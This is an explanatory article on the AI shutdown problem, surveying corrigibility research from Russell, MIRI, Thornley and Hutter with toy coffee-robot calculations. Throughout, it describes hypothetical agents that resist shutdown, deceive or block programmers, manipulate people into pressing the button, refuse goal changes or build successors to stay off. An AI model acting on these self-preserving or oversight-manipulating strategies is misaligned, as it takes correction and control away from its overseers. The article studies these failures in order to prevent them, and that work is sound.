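# Making shutdown an AI agent's main goal

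## Why an agent may resist shutdown, and what it means to make shutdown its goal

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as booking a flight. Its operators need to be able to turn it off, which usually only means stopping a process on a computer. AI safety researchers worry that more capable agents might understand what the off switch does and resist being turned off. Most of their work on this problem tries to prevent that resistance. A smaller body of work instead makes shutdown the agent's main goal, then makes shutdown hard to achieve. Under this plan, a weak agent works for its users in exchange for being shut down, while an agent capable enough to be dangerous shuts itself down.

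*Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the intended end state of shutdown as a program that suspends itself safely to disk and leaves no hidden copy behind to pursue the old goal.

### Goals, utility and reward

Take a household robot whose job is to fetch coffee. Its final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is coffee on the desk. Finding a clean cup is a sub-goal, which the robot pursues only because it leads to the coffee. A utility function puts a number on each way things could turn out, say 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The robot can't be certain what its actions will lead to, so for each action it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the robot takes the action with the highest sum. If the stairs carry a 10% risk of a spill and the lift a 2%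 risk, the stairs score 0.90 and the lift 0.98, and the robot waits for the lift. (It will wait all morning if it has to. Nobody put speed into the utility function.)

An agent's policy is the complete rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but often the agent learns it. In reinforcement learning, the training program gives the agent a number, called the reward, after each step and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

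Reward is part of an agent's training set-up, while utility describes what the agent pursues after training. A robot rewarded for every cup of coffee it delivers might come to want coffee on desks, or it might come to want people to thank it, and it could behave the same way during training in either case. Here, an agent "wants" an outcome if it reliably picks the actions that make that outcome more likely, whether or not it has feelings.

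### The coffee argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known argument that an agent may resist shutdown, which he summarized as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*). A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so a robot clever enough to know this will treat the switch as a risk to its task. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody switches it off, and a 1% chance that it damages itself while disabling the switch. Going straight to the kitchen gives it a 95% chance of delivering the coffee, while disabling the switch first gives it a 99% chance. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though no one gave it the goal of surviving.

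*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange in which Russell makes the point more starkly. He imagines a toy decision problem in which only coffee earns reward, a human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's best policy is to press the button. This result doesn't depend on the goal being coffee, and Russell thinks it also holds for curing cancer or computing digits of pi. The general claim, called instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying on and gaining resources.

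Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, answered that the robot's motive to stay on disappears once the coffee has arrived, and that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the objective. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, added that attacking people is risky for the robot too and would rarely be its best plan. Russell replied to Zador that attacking people is the best plan in the problem as he had set it up. He pointed out to LeCun that Facebook had once maximized clicks and later had to stop, so capable people do give machines the wrong objectives.

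Both sides have a point, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since made their disagreement more precise. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates two claims that are usually worded as one: that staying on or gaining power would help with a great many goals, and that a great many agents will in fact pursue these things. He remarks that money would help with most of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he applies this to shutdown. An agent may have several final goals, including respect for human preferences, and self-preservation can serve one of them while harming the set as a whole.

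The coffee argument shows that an agent can have a reason to resist shutdown, but that reason is decisive only if the agent has a single simple goal and an easy way to resist. The behavior of existing systems fits this mixed picture. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven current models mostly complied with shutdown requests they could verify, though none did so in every scenario and some put their unfinished task first.

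Russell wrote that the danger comes with "more or less *any*" definite objective, and Conitzer picks up on the words "more or less". An obvious exception is an agent whose objective is its own shutdown, which has no use for staying on except to reach the switch. LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee applies in an extreme form here, because an agent that reaches this goal is no longer there to pursue anything else. But Thorstad's caution also applies, since an agent with shutdown among its goals has a reason to shut down, and whether it acts on that reason depends on its other goals.

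### Obeying, being indifferent, and wanting

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, treats the shutdown part as an engineering problem with three requirements: the agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. It also matters why an agent never resists shutdown, since different agents might have quite different reasons.

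It might simply obey. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give this an exact form. Write H = 0 for a human request to shut down and S = 0 for the agent being off. A policy is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where "do" means that we imagine somebody making the request from outside, whatever led up to it. An obedient agent needn't like being off. Thorstad's illustration is a dog that picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to: left alone the dog would sooner eat the thing, but given the request it lets go. The definition also puts no limit on what the agent does beforehand. A chatbot trained to keep its user talking could steer the conversation so that the user never thinks of ending it, and it would still count as obedient. For this reason Carey and Everitt add further conditions, among them that the human really does ask for shutdown whenever shutdown is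 needed.

An agent might instead be indifferent to shutdown. It expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to prevent the press or cause it. But as Carey and Everitt point out, an indifferent agent may also have no incentive to keep the shutdown mechanism working, or to avoid building other agents that ignore it. An indifferent coffee robot would let its owner reach the button, but might not repair the button if it broke.

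Finally, the agent might be shutdown-seeking, meaning that it ranks its own shutdown above every other outcome. In Thorstad's presentation of a theorem by Thornley, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

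Wanting shutdown does not make an agent obedient. While its makers are asking it to shut down, it appears perfectly compliant because it wants the same thing. If they ask it to keep running for another hour, the request conflicts with its goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), who defend the idea in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, concede that their agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. Such an agent could even refuse to be turned off. Suppose it wants to be off permanently, and its makers ask it to pause overnight so that they can rewrite its goals. Pausing would make permanent shutdown less likely, so the agent has a reason to refuse.

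An experiment in which agents stop on request therefore can't distinguish an obedient agent from one whose goal was already to shut down. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to ask the agent to keep running, or leave a shutdown switch within its reach and make no request.

### Three ways to rank shutdown first

Goldstein and Robinson make shutdown the agent's only final goal. Everything else, including useful work, is at most a sub-goal. If being off has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0, the expected utility of an action is the probability that it ends in shutdown. The goal has to favour shutdown soon, because every machine stops some day and an agent that merely wanted to be off eventually would have little reason to do anything.

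Conitzer discusses a version in which the agent's first goal is to get itself shut down and its second, if that fails, is the ordinary task of helping its users. This agent cares about the task in its own right, so it has something to do when it cannot get shut down. A strict ranking would cause trouble, because the agent would give up any amount of the task for the smallest improvement in its chance of shutdown and would never quite stop looking for one. If shutdown has a large but finite value, the agent stops looking once the expected gain from searching is smaller than the loss to the task.

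The third arrangement comes from *Corrigibility*, a paper by Soares and three colleagues. Three of the four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their model, the agent follows a normal utility function, U_N, which values its ordinary task, until someone presses the button. After that, it follows a shutdown utility function, U_S, which assigns high utility to shutting down and low utility to anything else. If the high value exceeds what the agent can expect from its ordinary task, the agent prefers that the button be pressed. The researchers consider this a fault and prove that a large enough utility for shutting down will produce it. The agent gets that utility only after a press, so it gains nothing extra by shutting down on its own. It therefore directs its efforts at the button and whoever can press it, which makes this arrangement the most worrying for people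 nearby.

### What use is an agent that wants to be off?

Conitzer asks why anyone would build an AI whose goal is to get itself shut down. Such an agent can still be useful because designers don't have to make shutdown easy. They can put the switch out of reach, so that an agent with a fallback task works on that task instead. Or they can offer shutdown as a reward for work, which motivates even an agent with no other goal. Goldstein and Robinson use the term "unfriendly environment" for one that keeps the agent from shutting down until it gains a dangerous capability. Conitzer would place the switch between two sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), one inside the other.

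The coffee robot shows how an agent might work in exchange for being shut down, and how that arrangement could fail. Suppose the robot's only final goal is to be off soon. Its switch is in a locked cupboard, and the owner has promised to press it after the robot delivers a hundred cups. The robot can't pick locks, and waiting won't get it switched off. If it believes the promise, its best chance is to fetch coffee, even though it doesn't care about coffee. If it later learns to pick locks, it can open the cupboard and switch itself off sooner, before delivering all the cups. Even without picking the lock, it could pour coffee over the owner's laptop until the owner pulls the plug. The more the goal favours speed, the more reason the robot has to ruin the laptop instead of delivering a hundred cups.

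Each of these routes corresponds to a prediction about what shutdown-seeking agents will do, and each prediction has supporters. The simplest is that the agent shuts down at the first opportunity. Goldstein and Robinson expect this of an AI with access to its own off button. Such an agent is harmless but does no work for its users.

A second prediction is that the agent will try to get people to shut it down. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent unable to press its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to press it. This would put the programmers in an awkward position, because using the button as intended, to shut down a misbehaving system, would reward the agent for misbehaving.

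The hopeful prediction is that the agent will work as a tripwire, a mechanism that reveals or stops a system once it reaches a dangerous capability. For this to work, opening the lock must require exactly the skill that the designers fear. A clever system may want to avoid setting off an ordinary tripwire, but Conitzer's agent wants to set it off and is, in his words, a "willing—indeed eager—participant".

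In all three predictions the agent has the same motive, but its easiest route to shutdown differs. Which route is easiest depends at least as much on the surroundings (how strong the lock is, how credible the promise is, how easily people are frightened) as on the agent. An agent that shuts down at once when it can reach the switch may behave quite differently when only a person can reach it.

They also all assume that training has produced an agent that wants shutdown, but it may not have. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a learner that confuses reward with the value of what lies ahead could come to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It would then have a reason to stay on so that it could keep repeating those steps. The coffee robot, for example, would walk up to the cupboard again and again without ever opening it.

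## MIRI's shutdown utility function when shutdown pays too much

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that works on its ordinary task, shuts down when somebody presses a button, and does nothing to influence whether anybody presses it. They gave the agent some utility for shutting down after a press, and then asked how much it should get. If the amount is too large, the agent seeks its own shutdown, which they considered a failure. They presented the result at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015 and treated the button as a toy problem. They did not expect anyone to fit one to a real machine, but hoped to learn something about correcting agents in general from a small, exact model.

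### The three-step model

The agent first takes an action from a finite set. The programmers then either press the button or don't, and the agent sees which. The agent then takes a second action and the scenario ends. For each possible first action, the agent estimates the chance of a press, and it can work out what it would do next in either case. It can therefore compare first actions by expected utility, much as the coffee robot compared the stairs with the lift. The difference is that this agent's first action can change the chance that somebody presses the button.

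The agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. U_N is the programmers' "first stab" at writing down what they want, and they include the button because they don't fully trust it. In the simplest version, U_S equals c_high if the agent's second action is to shut down and a smaller number, c_low, if it is anything else.

Soares and colleagues want the combination of the two to meet five conditions, which they call desiderata:

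1. After a press, the agent does best by shutting down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. The agent has reason to build other agents, or successors to itself, only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximizes U_N.

Any c_high above c_low makes the agent shut down after a press. If the agent followed U_S alone, the sizes of the two numbers wouldn't matter, because 1 and 0 rank its options in the same order as 1,000 and 0. But the agent weighs U_S against U_N when it chooses its first action, so whether c_high is 1 or 1,000 matters a great deal.

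### How a large payoff makes manipulation worthwhile

Theorem 2 in *Corrigibility* covers the case where c_high is too large. Soares and colleagues omit the proof because it mirrors that of Theorem 1, but it is only a few lines long.

Suppose the agent can choose between a default action and a manipulative one. The default is worth v under U_N if nobody presses the button, and it leaves a probability p of a press. The manipulative action costs the agent k, so it is worth only v − k if nobody presses, but it raises the probability of a press to q. After a press the agent shuts down and gets c_high, whichever action it took first. The expected utilities are:

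Default: (1 − p) × v + p × c_high

Manipulation: (1 − q) × (v − k) + q × c_high

Subtracting the first from the second gives:

(q − p) × (c_high − v) − (1 − q) × k

The first part is the agent's gain from manipulation: the extra chance of a press, multiplied by how much better a press is than ordinary work. The second part is the cost, which the agent bears only if nobody presses the button after all. Manipulation is the better choice whenever:

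c_high > v + (1 − q) × k / (q − p)

The right-hand side is a finite number, so there is always some c_high large enough to exceed it. That proves the theorem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that U_N counts the cups of coffee a robot delivers. By default it delivers 10 cups, with a 0.1 chance that somebody presses the button. If it spills two of the cups outside the programmers' office, it delivers only 8, but the programmers' alarm raises the chance of a press to 0.6. The threshold for c_high is 10 + 0.4 × 2 / 0.5, or 11.6. If c_high is 11, the default scores 10.1 and spilling scores 9.8, so the robot delivers all 10 cups. If c_high is 12, the default scores 10.2 and spilling scores 10.4, so the robot spills the two cups. If spilling a tenth of a cup would cause the same alarm, the threshold falls to 10.08.

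If the manipulation is certain to work, q is 1 and the damage it does drops out of the formula. U_S counts that damage only if the button stays unpressed, and after a press it gives the robot the same c_high whatever the robot did before. So a robot that could guarantee a press by spilling all ten cups would do so whenever c_high was above 10.

Theorem 1 covers the opposite case, in which c_high is too low. The agent will then give up some utility to make a button press less likely, for instance by deceiving the programmers or blocking their way to the button. This is the familiar coffee argument, with the agent's loss from shutdown written as a number.

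Soares and colleagues reject the obvious patch of subtracting utility for manipulation, because an agent that still gains from influencing the programmers would search for methods that the definition of manipulation had missed. They think running such a search is a mistake even if it never succeeds. They compare the patch to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil, and would rather remove the agent's reason to manipulate anyone.

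### Finding the balance

The simplest way to remove that reason is to make both outcomes equally good. Soares and colleagues set

c_high = the largest value of U_N that the agent can achieve if nobody presses the button.

In the coffee example this is 10. Spilling two cups then scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 10, or 9.2. The default scores 10, so the robot has no reason to spill anything.

The balance needn't be perfect if the robot loses a lot of utility by manipulating the button. Suppose the robot can also tape over the button, which reduces the chance of a press from 0.1 to zero, and that it loses as much utility by taping as by spilling. The table shows the range in which the robot does neither.

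| Cost of either action, in cups | Tapes over the button if c_high is below | Spills coffee if c_high is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10 | 11.6 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10.08 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 10.008 |

Almost any sensible value would work in the first row, but the last row leaves hardly any room for error. Soares and colleagues also note that c_high has to be closer to the balancing value as manipulation gets easier. More capable agents will presumably find easier ways to manipulate people, so the margin for error shrinks as mistakes become more dangerous.

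A fixed number also goes out of date when the agent's prospects change. Suppose the office runs low on coffee beans and the robot can now deliver only three cups. Its c_high is still 10, so shutdown has become far more attractive than work. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that wins the lottery and then has reason to prevent its shutdown, and another that suffers a loss and decides to get its button pressed.

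### Utility indifference

The designers can have the agent recalculate the payoff to keep the balance as circumstances change. This idea comes from Armstrong (2010). *Utility indifference* describes a person with a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. An AI that cared whether the explosives went off would first take control of the detonator or the person. If it valued its destruction exactly as much as a successful rebellion, it would probably leave both alone, because that plan is simpler. Armstrong therefore proposed adjusting the AI's utility in the worlds where the explosives go off until its expected utility there matches that in the other worlds.

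In the three-step model, Soares and colleagues add a correction to U_S after a press. For each first action, the correction is:

(expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses)

The first term compensates the agent for the work it would have done, and the second subtracts what it expected to get from U_S. The expected utility of a first action is therefore its expected U_N given no press, however likely a press is. In the coffee example, the default is worth 10 and spilling is worth 8, whatever the original c_high was and however many people rush to the button, so the robot won't give up any coffee to change the chance of a press.

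A drawback is that an indifferent agent also won't give up anything to make its shutdown go well. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains this with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one she gets. The attendant promises to top up the blue box until it matches the red one. The player should put all her money in the red box, because the attendant will make up for anything missing from the blue one. An indifferent agent likewise puts all its effort into the case where nobody presses the shutdown button. If it controls a fleet of drones, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure that they land safely instead of crashing after someone presses the button.

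Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a construction site. If making the machines obey shutdown commands takes any time, the agent leaves that feature out, however badly U_S rates the result, because the correction makes up for the whole loss. *Utility indifference*, from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the expected U_S, so the compensation grows as the agent makes its own shutdown worse. A self-modifying agent could remove its shutdown function without expecting to lose any utility.

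The timing of the calculation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that sets the compensation only once the agent has reached the button. Such an agent lets people shut it down if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its utility. But if it could put the button's parts to slightly better use, it would dismantle the button.

### The coin and the mechanical arm

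Indifference was supposed to stop the agent from pressing its own shutdown button, but it doesn't fully prevent this. Soares and colleagues show why with an example in which the agent gets 10 units of U_N if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10. The correction makes the pressed case worth 10 too, so building the arm has an expected utility of 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which has no effect on the coin. It acts as if committing to press the button after tails could prevent the coin from landing tails.

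The same reasoning applies at much longer odds. An agent might take a gamble and arrange for the button to be pressed in every case except the one where it wins. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever the gamble failed, so that the programmers would press the button. Theorem 2 describes the same danger, but here it arises without anyone setting c_high too high.

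Soares and colleagues suggest that a different kind of reasoning might solve this problem. The agent would consider what would happen if it intervened on the button, instead of what it could infer from an unpressed one. They are less hopeful about fixing the agent's neglect of its heavy machinery, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

Arbital describes other attempts. In one, the agent treats the probability of a press as fixed at 25%, whatever it really is. It can't gain by changing that probability, but it can still gain by choosing the circumstances in which the press happens. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if the asteroid hits, and by its own calculation this reduces the chance of an impact to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed having the agent ignore whatever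 causes the press, so that it would have no reason to link the button to the asteroid. But such an agent might also ignore real connections between the button and the rest of the world, and so give almost no weight to the world it is actually in.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes what the agent is rewarded for. In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and must pass over a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. If its designers reward it for accepting requests, its best plan is to keep going back over the tile to trigger more of them. This is the problem in Theorem 2, with a reward in place of c_high. Hudson instead lets the agent refuse requests without penalty and scores each move by how well the agent would do if it refused. The agent also gets a small bonus for choosing to accept, whether or not a request ever arrives, so it gains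 nothing by causing one.

Hudson claims that this satisfies every condition on the 2015 list except the one about building other agents, which needs an extension. But the agent still has no strict reason not to block requests if it can do so without giving anything up. Hudson's evidence so far comes from mathematical proofs, small grid worlds and a prompt-level experiment with language models.

### What counts as shutting down?

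The three-step model labels some of the agent's second actions as shutdowns, which Soares and colleagues admit is unrealistic. A program that runs on one computer and has had little contact with the outside world could save itself to disk and turn off the power. But suppose the agent is halfway through constructing a building when somebody presses the button. If it lets go of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has built so far, parts of it must stay active for hours or days, which is unusual for a shutdown. If it is told to dispose of dangerous materials first, it could follow the wording of that instruction in a harmful way.

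Yudkowsky treats this as a separate problem from the button, because even an agent with no urge to touch the button needs a safe goal to adopt once it is pressed. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* gives an extreme example of an unsafe goal. An agent that wants to be off might first build a second agent to make sure that nobody ever turns the first one back on, and the second agent might convert all the matter in the universe to that purpose. After the button is pressed, the first agent no longer cares about U_N, so it has no competing goal that would make it stop once it is likely enough to stay off. Giving every outcome the same utility doesn't help, because the agent then has no reason to choose a harmless action over a harmful one.

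One reader of that entry suggests a more modest goal, a chance of more than 99.999% that the agent runs a particular power-off routine, but points out that the agent could get around this by copying itself first.

This difficulty affects any agent whose main goal is shutdown, including one without a button. Goldstein and Robinson nevertheless argue that shutdown is easier to define than the other goals people might give an AI. They could be right even if nobody can yet define shutdown well enough.

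### Agents that pay for a press

The 2015 theorems apply to agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley's three 2024 theorems apply more widely and also cover when an agent will act on its incentives. The first shows that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will reliably act on that preference. Its proof relies mainly on the assumption that an agent prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better. Even the slightest preference is enough, because in this theorem the agent gives up nothing by trying to cause or prevent a press. The coffee robot is in this position if it can cause alarm without spilling any coffee.

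Thornley's second theorem makes it look difficult for a useful agent to have no preference about the button. He imagines an agent that can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair and its preferences are consistent, it can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, which often gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

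*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reaches a similar conclusion. If an agent won't give up anything to move between a pressed outcome and either of two unpressed ones, it seems indifferent between the pressed outcome and each of the others. But if it prefers one unpressed outcome to the other, it can't be indifferent in both cases. It must be unable to rank some of its options, whereas a standard expected-utility maximizer can rank them all. Thornley has explored building agents with such gaps in their preferences. Hudson objects that this can reduce their performance and still doesn't guarantee that people can correct them.

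The third theorem concerns agents that give up work to cause or prevent shutdown. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does 5 units of work now and could do 4 later, but would rather be shut down than do those 4. Suppose it is also patient enough to prefer 5 units now and 4 later to 6 now and 1 later. It must then prefer 5 units followed by shutdown to 6 followed by 1, so it will give up a unit of work now to have the button pressed later. If it preferred to stay on, a similar argument would show that it would give up work to prevent the press.

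The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up. Designers can't easily avoid this by making agents impatient, because an agent that cares only about the next moment is of little use. Thornley also doesn't trust training that teaches an agent to dislike interfering with the button. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought to punish. For example, it could learn not to touch the button but still frighten someone into pressing it. Its dislike of interfering might also be too weak to resist an unusually good opportunity.

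Thorstad questions whether designers should forbid agents from causing a press. He drops this condition from his version of the problem because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when it is about to cause a catastrophe. Soares and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can raise the chance of a press without manipulating anyone, even if doing so sets back its task. For example, a coffee robot might stop work to report its own faulty brakes. The robot that spills coffee to alarm the programmers also raises the chance of a press while setting back its task, and a high c_high rewards both robots.

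## Universal agents with negative rewards

In MIRI's model, the designers choose how much utility the agent gets for shutting down, and the agent seeks shutdown if they set this too high. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an agent for which shutdown is always worth 0, because it collects no reward after it stops running. The agent therefore avoids shutdown if staying on brings positive rewards, and seeks it if staying on brings only negative ones.

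### AIXI and its missing probability

The agent is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It initially assumes only that some program could generate its surroundings, and it considers all such programs at once. Each program starts with a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so every extra bit halves the weight. As percepts arrive, the programs that predicted them gain weight and the others lose it. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the programs by weight, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

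No computer can run AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can even converge on AIXI's choices through successive guesses, although one can for a version whose expected reward is arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI maximizes reward by definition, so its goal can't differ from its reward as a trained robot's can. The 2016 theorems therefore show which behavior maximizes reward under a given scheme, but not what a real learner would learn from it.

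Some of the programs that AIXI considers eventually stop or get stuck in a loop, and never produce another percept. No algorithm can filter out all of them, because it would have to solve the halting problem, which means deciding for every program whether it ever stops. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Such an incomplete set of probabilities is called a semimeasure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a semimeasure as a random sequence that may be finite or infinite, like the output of a machine that may halt or run forever.

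Suppose an environment gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and there are no others. Martin and colleagues read the missing 0.1 as the agent's chance of dying at that step. In general, they define the chance of death in an environment ν as

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where h is the history so far, a is the action the agent has just taken, and the sum runs over all percepts e. "Death" here means only that the percepts and actions stop, which is what a permanent shutdown amounts to for a machine. The definition suits AIXI because its policy turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If no percept arrives, the policy has nothing to work on.

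### Why death is worth zero

Death can also be defined as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, where it receives the same percept forever. The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximizes expected reward if the reward in the death state is 0 (Theorem 5 in the 2016 paper).

For the proof, Martin and colleagues take any environment with missing probability and build a second one from it. They add a new percept with reward 0, give it exactly the missing probability, and make it repeat forever once it appears. Histories without the new percept keep their old probabilities and rewards, and every step in the death state adds 0, so any policy has the same expected total reward in both environments. An agent that maximizes this total will behave the same way in both. The agent can therefore take its own death into account without having any concept of death, and it does so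 as if death had a reward of 0.

The next two theorems concern a simpler agent, AIμ, which already knows the true environment. Martin and colleagues assume that the agent always has at least one action whose value isn't 0, because otherwise it would have no interesting choice to make.

Theorem 7 covers rewards of 0 or more. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. At least one other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative. The agent therefore never takes the deadly action. Theorem 8 covers rewards that are all negative. Certain death still has a value of 0, but any action that leaves a chance of surviving the step has a negative value, so the agent takes a deadly action whenever one is available.

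### Shifting every reward

Adding the same number to every reward usually changes nothing. If an agent runs forever and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, adding c to each reward adds c + γc + γ²c and so on, or c / (1 − γ), to the value of every policy. The best policy stays the best. But an agent that dies after n steps collects the extra c only n times, so the shift adds

c × (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ).

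This amount depends on n, so a positive c favours long lives and a negative c favours short ones. Death has an implicit reward of 0, which stays the same when the other rewards are shifted. When rewards run from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than death. If the designers subtract 1 from all of them, they run from −1 to 0 and no outcome is better than death.

Shifting the rewards can change an agent's behavior even if they all stay positive. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which an agent can take a safe action with reward 1 or a risky action with reward 2. The risky action has a 1/2 chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the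 safe action. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards makes the safe policy worth 0.4 and the risky one about 0.47, so the agent accepts an even chance of death at every step. This doesn't contradict Theorem 7, which rules out only certain death.

Martin and colleagues call this sensitivity surprising and trace it to AIXI's use of semimeasures. Engineers often divide an agent's training into episodes, and De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) point out in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that the same sensitivity arises there. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it best to end an episode as quickly as possible, and some trained agents have learned to do this. Adding such a constant makes it best to prolong the episode.

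Subtracting the average reward, b, from each reward can speed up learning. De Asis and colleagues wanted to do this without changing which policy was best, so they treat the end of an episode as an endless loop with reward 0 and subtract b on every pass through the loop as well. These subtractions are equivalent to a single reward of −b / (1 − γ) at the end of the episode, which restores the original ranking of policies.

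The same fix works for Martin and colleagues' agents. If the designers add an explicit death state and shift its reward along with all the others, the shift no longer affects behavior. They can also make an agent seek shutdown without negative rewards. An agent that gets a reward between 0 and 1 per step while on, and 1 per step forever once off, behaves just like one that gets between −1 and 0 while on and 0 once off.

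### Does missing probability mean death?

Theorem 8 relies on interpreting missing probability as the chance of death, an interpretation Hutter himself has since questioned. He and Wyeth know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops producing percepts may have run out of predictions, which is different from predicting the agent's death.

Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and have the agent assume the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, which gives the same result as treating the missing probability as death. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever. The deadly action that was attractive in Theorem 8 is then as bad as any action can be, and the agent avoids it if any other action is better.

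In the example with the safe and risky actions, this reading has the opposite effect. The lowest reward in that example is 1, so the agent expects at least 1 per step even if the predictions stop. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, which is more than the safe action is worth.

Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that assuming the worst is right either. One could instead rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, which removes death from the model. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth adds that any application to safety would come much later. Designers who want an agent to seek shutdown can avoid the dispute by giving it an explicit death state, so they don't have to rely on how it interprets probabilities that add up to less than 1.

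### A tripwire set by the reward level

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the reward range to control how hard an agent tries to stay on, and they propose basing a tripwire on this. Earlier tripwire proposals required designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and Martin and colleagues doubt that any such condition would hold up against a sufficiently intelligent agent. An agent with negative rewards needs no such condition, because once it becomes competent enough to end its own run, it has a reason to do that instead of making itself more intelligent.

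They don't work out when this would happen, but an example with invented numbers shows how it could depend on the reward level. Suppose the coffee robot's switch is in a locked cupboard. The robot gets a reward of -0.5 for each step of delivering coffee, -1 for each step of picking the lock or standing idle, and 0 for being off. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before.

If the robot delivers coffee forever, its total cost is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 5. If it needs n steps to open the cupboard and switch itself off, its total cost is

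1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(n−1) = 10 × (1 − 0.9^n).

Six steps cost 4.69, which is less than 5, and seven steps cost 5.22. The robot therefore goes for the lock only if it can get out within six steps. If it needs longer, it delivers coffee. Changing the cost of work moves this limit:

| Cost of a step of work | Longest search worth making |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 steps |
| 0.5 | 6 steps |
| 0.8 | 15 steps |
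| 0.9 | 21 steps |

The less unpleasant the work, the better the robot has to be at picking locks before it gives up its job. How long it is willing to search also depends on how patient it is. If each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, a robot that gets a reward of −0.5 for each step of work will search for up to 68 steps.

The zero point matters here too. Suppose the designers add 1 to the reward for every step the robot is on, so that work earns 0.5 and picking the lock earns 0. Work is now worth 5 and the switch is worth nothing, so the robot never touches the cupboard. If the designers also give it 1 per step for being off, a six-step exit is worth 10 × 0.9^6, or 5.31, and a seven-step exit is worth 4.78, which restores the six-step limit.

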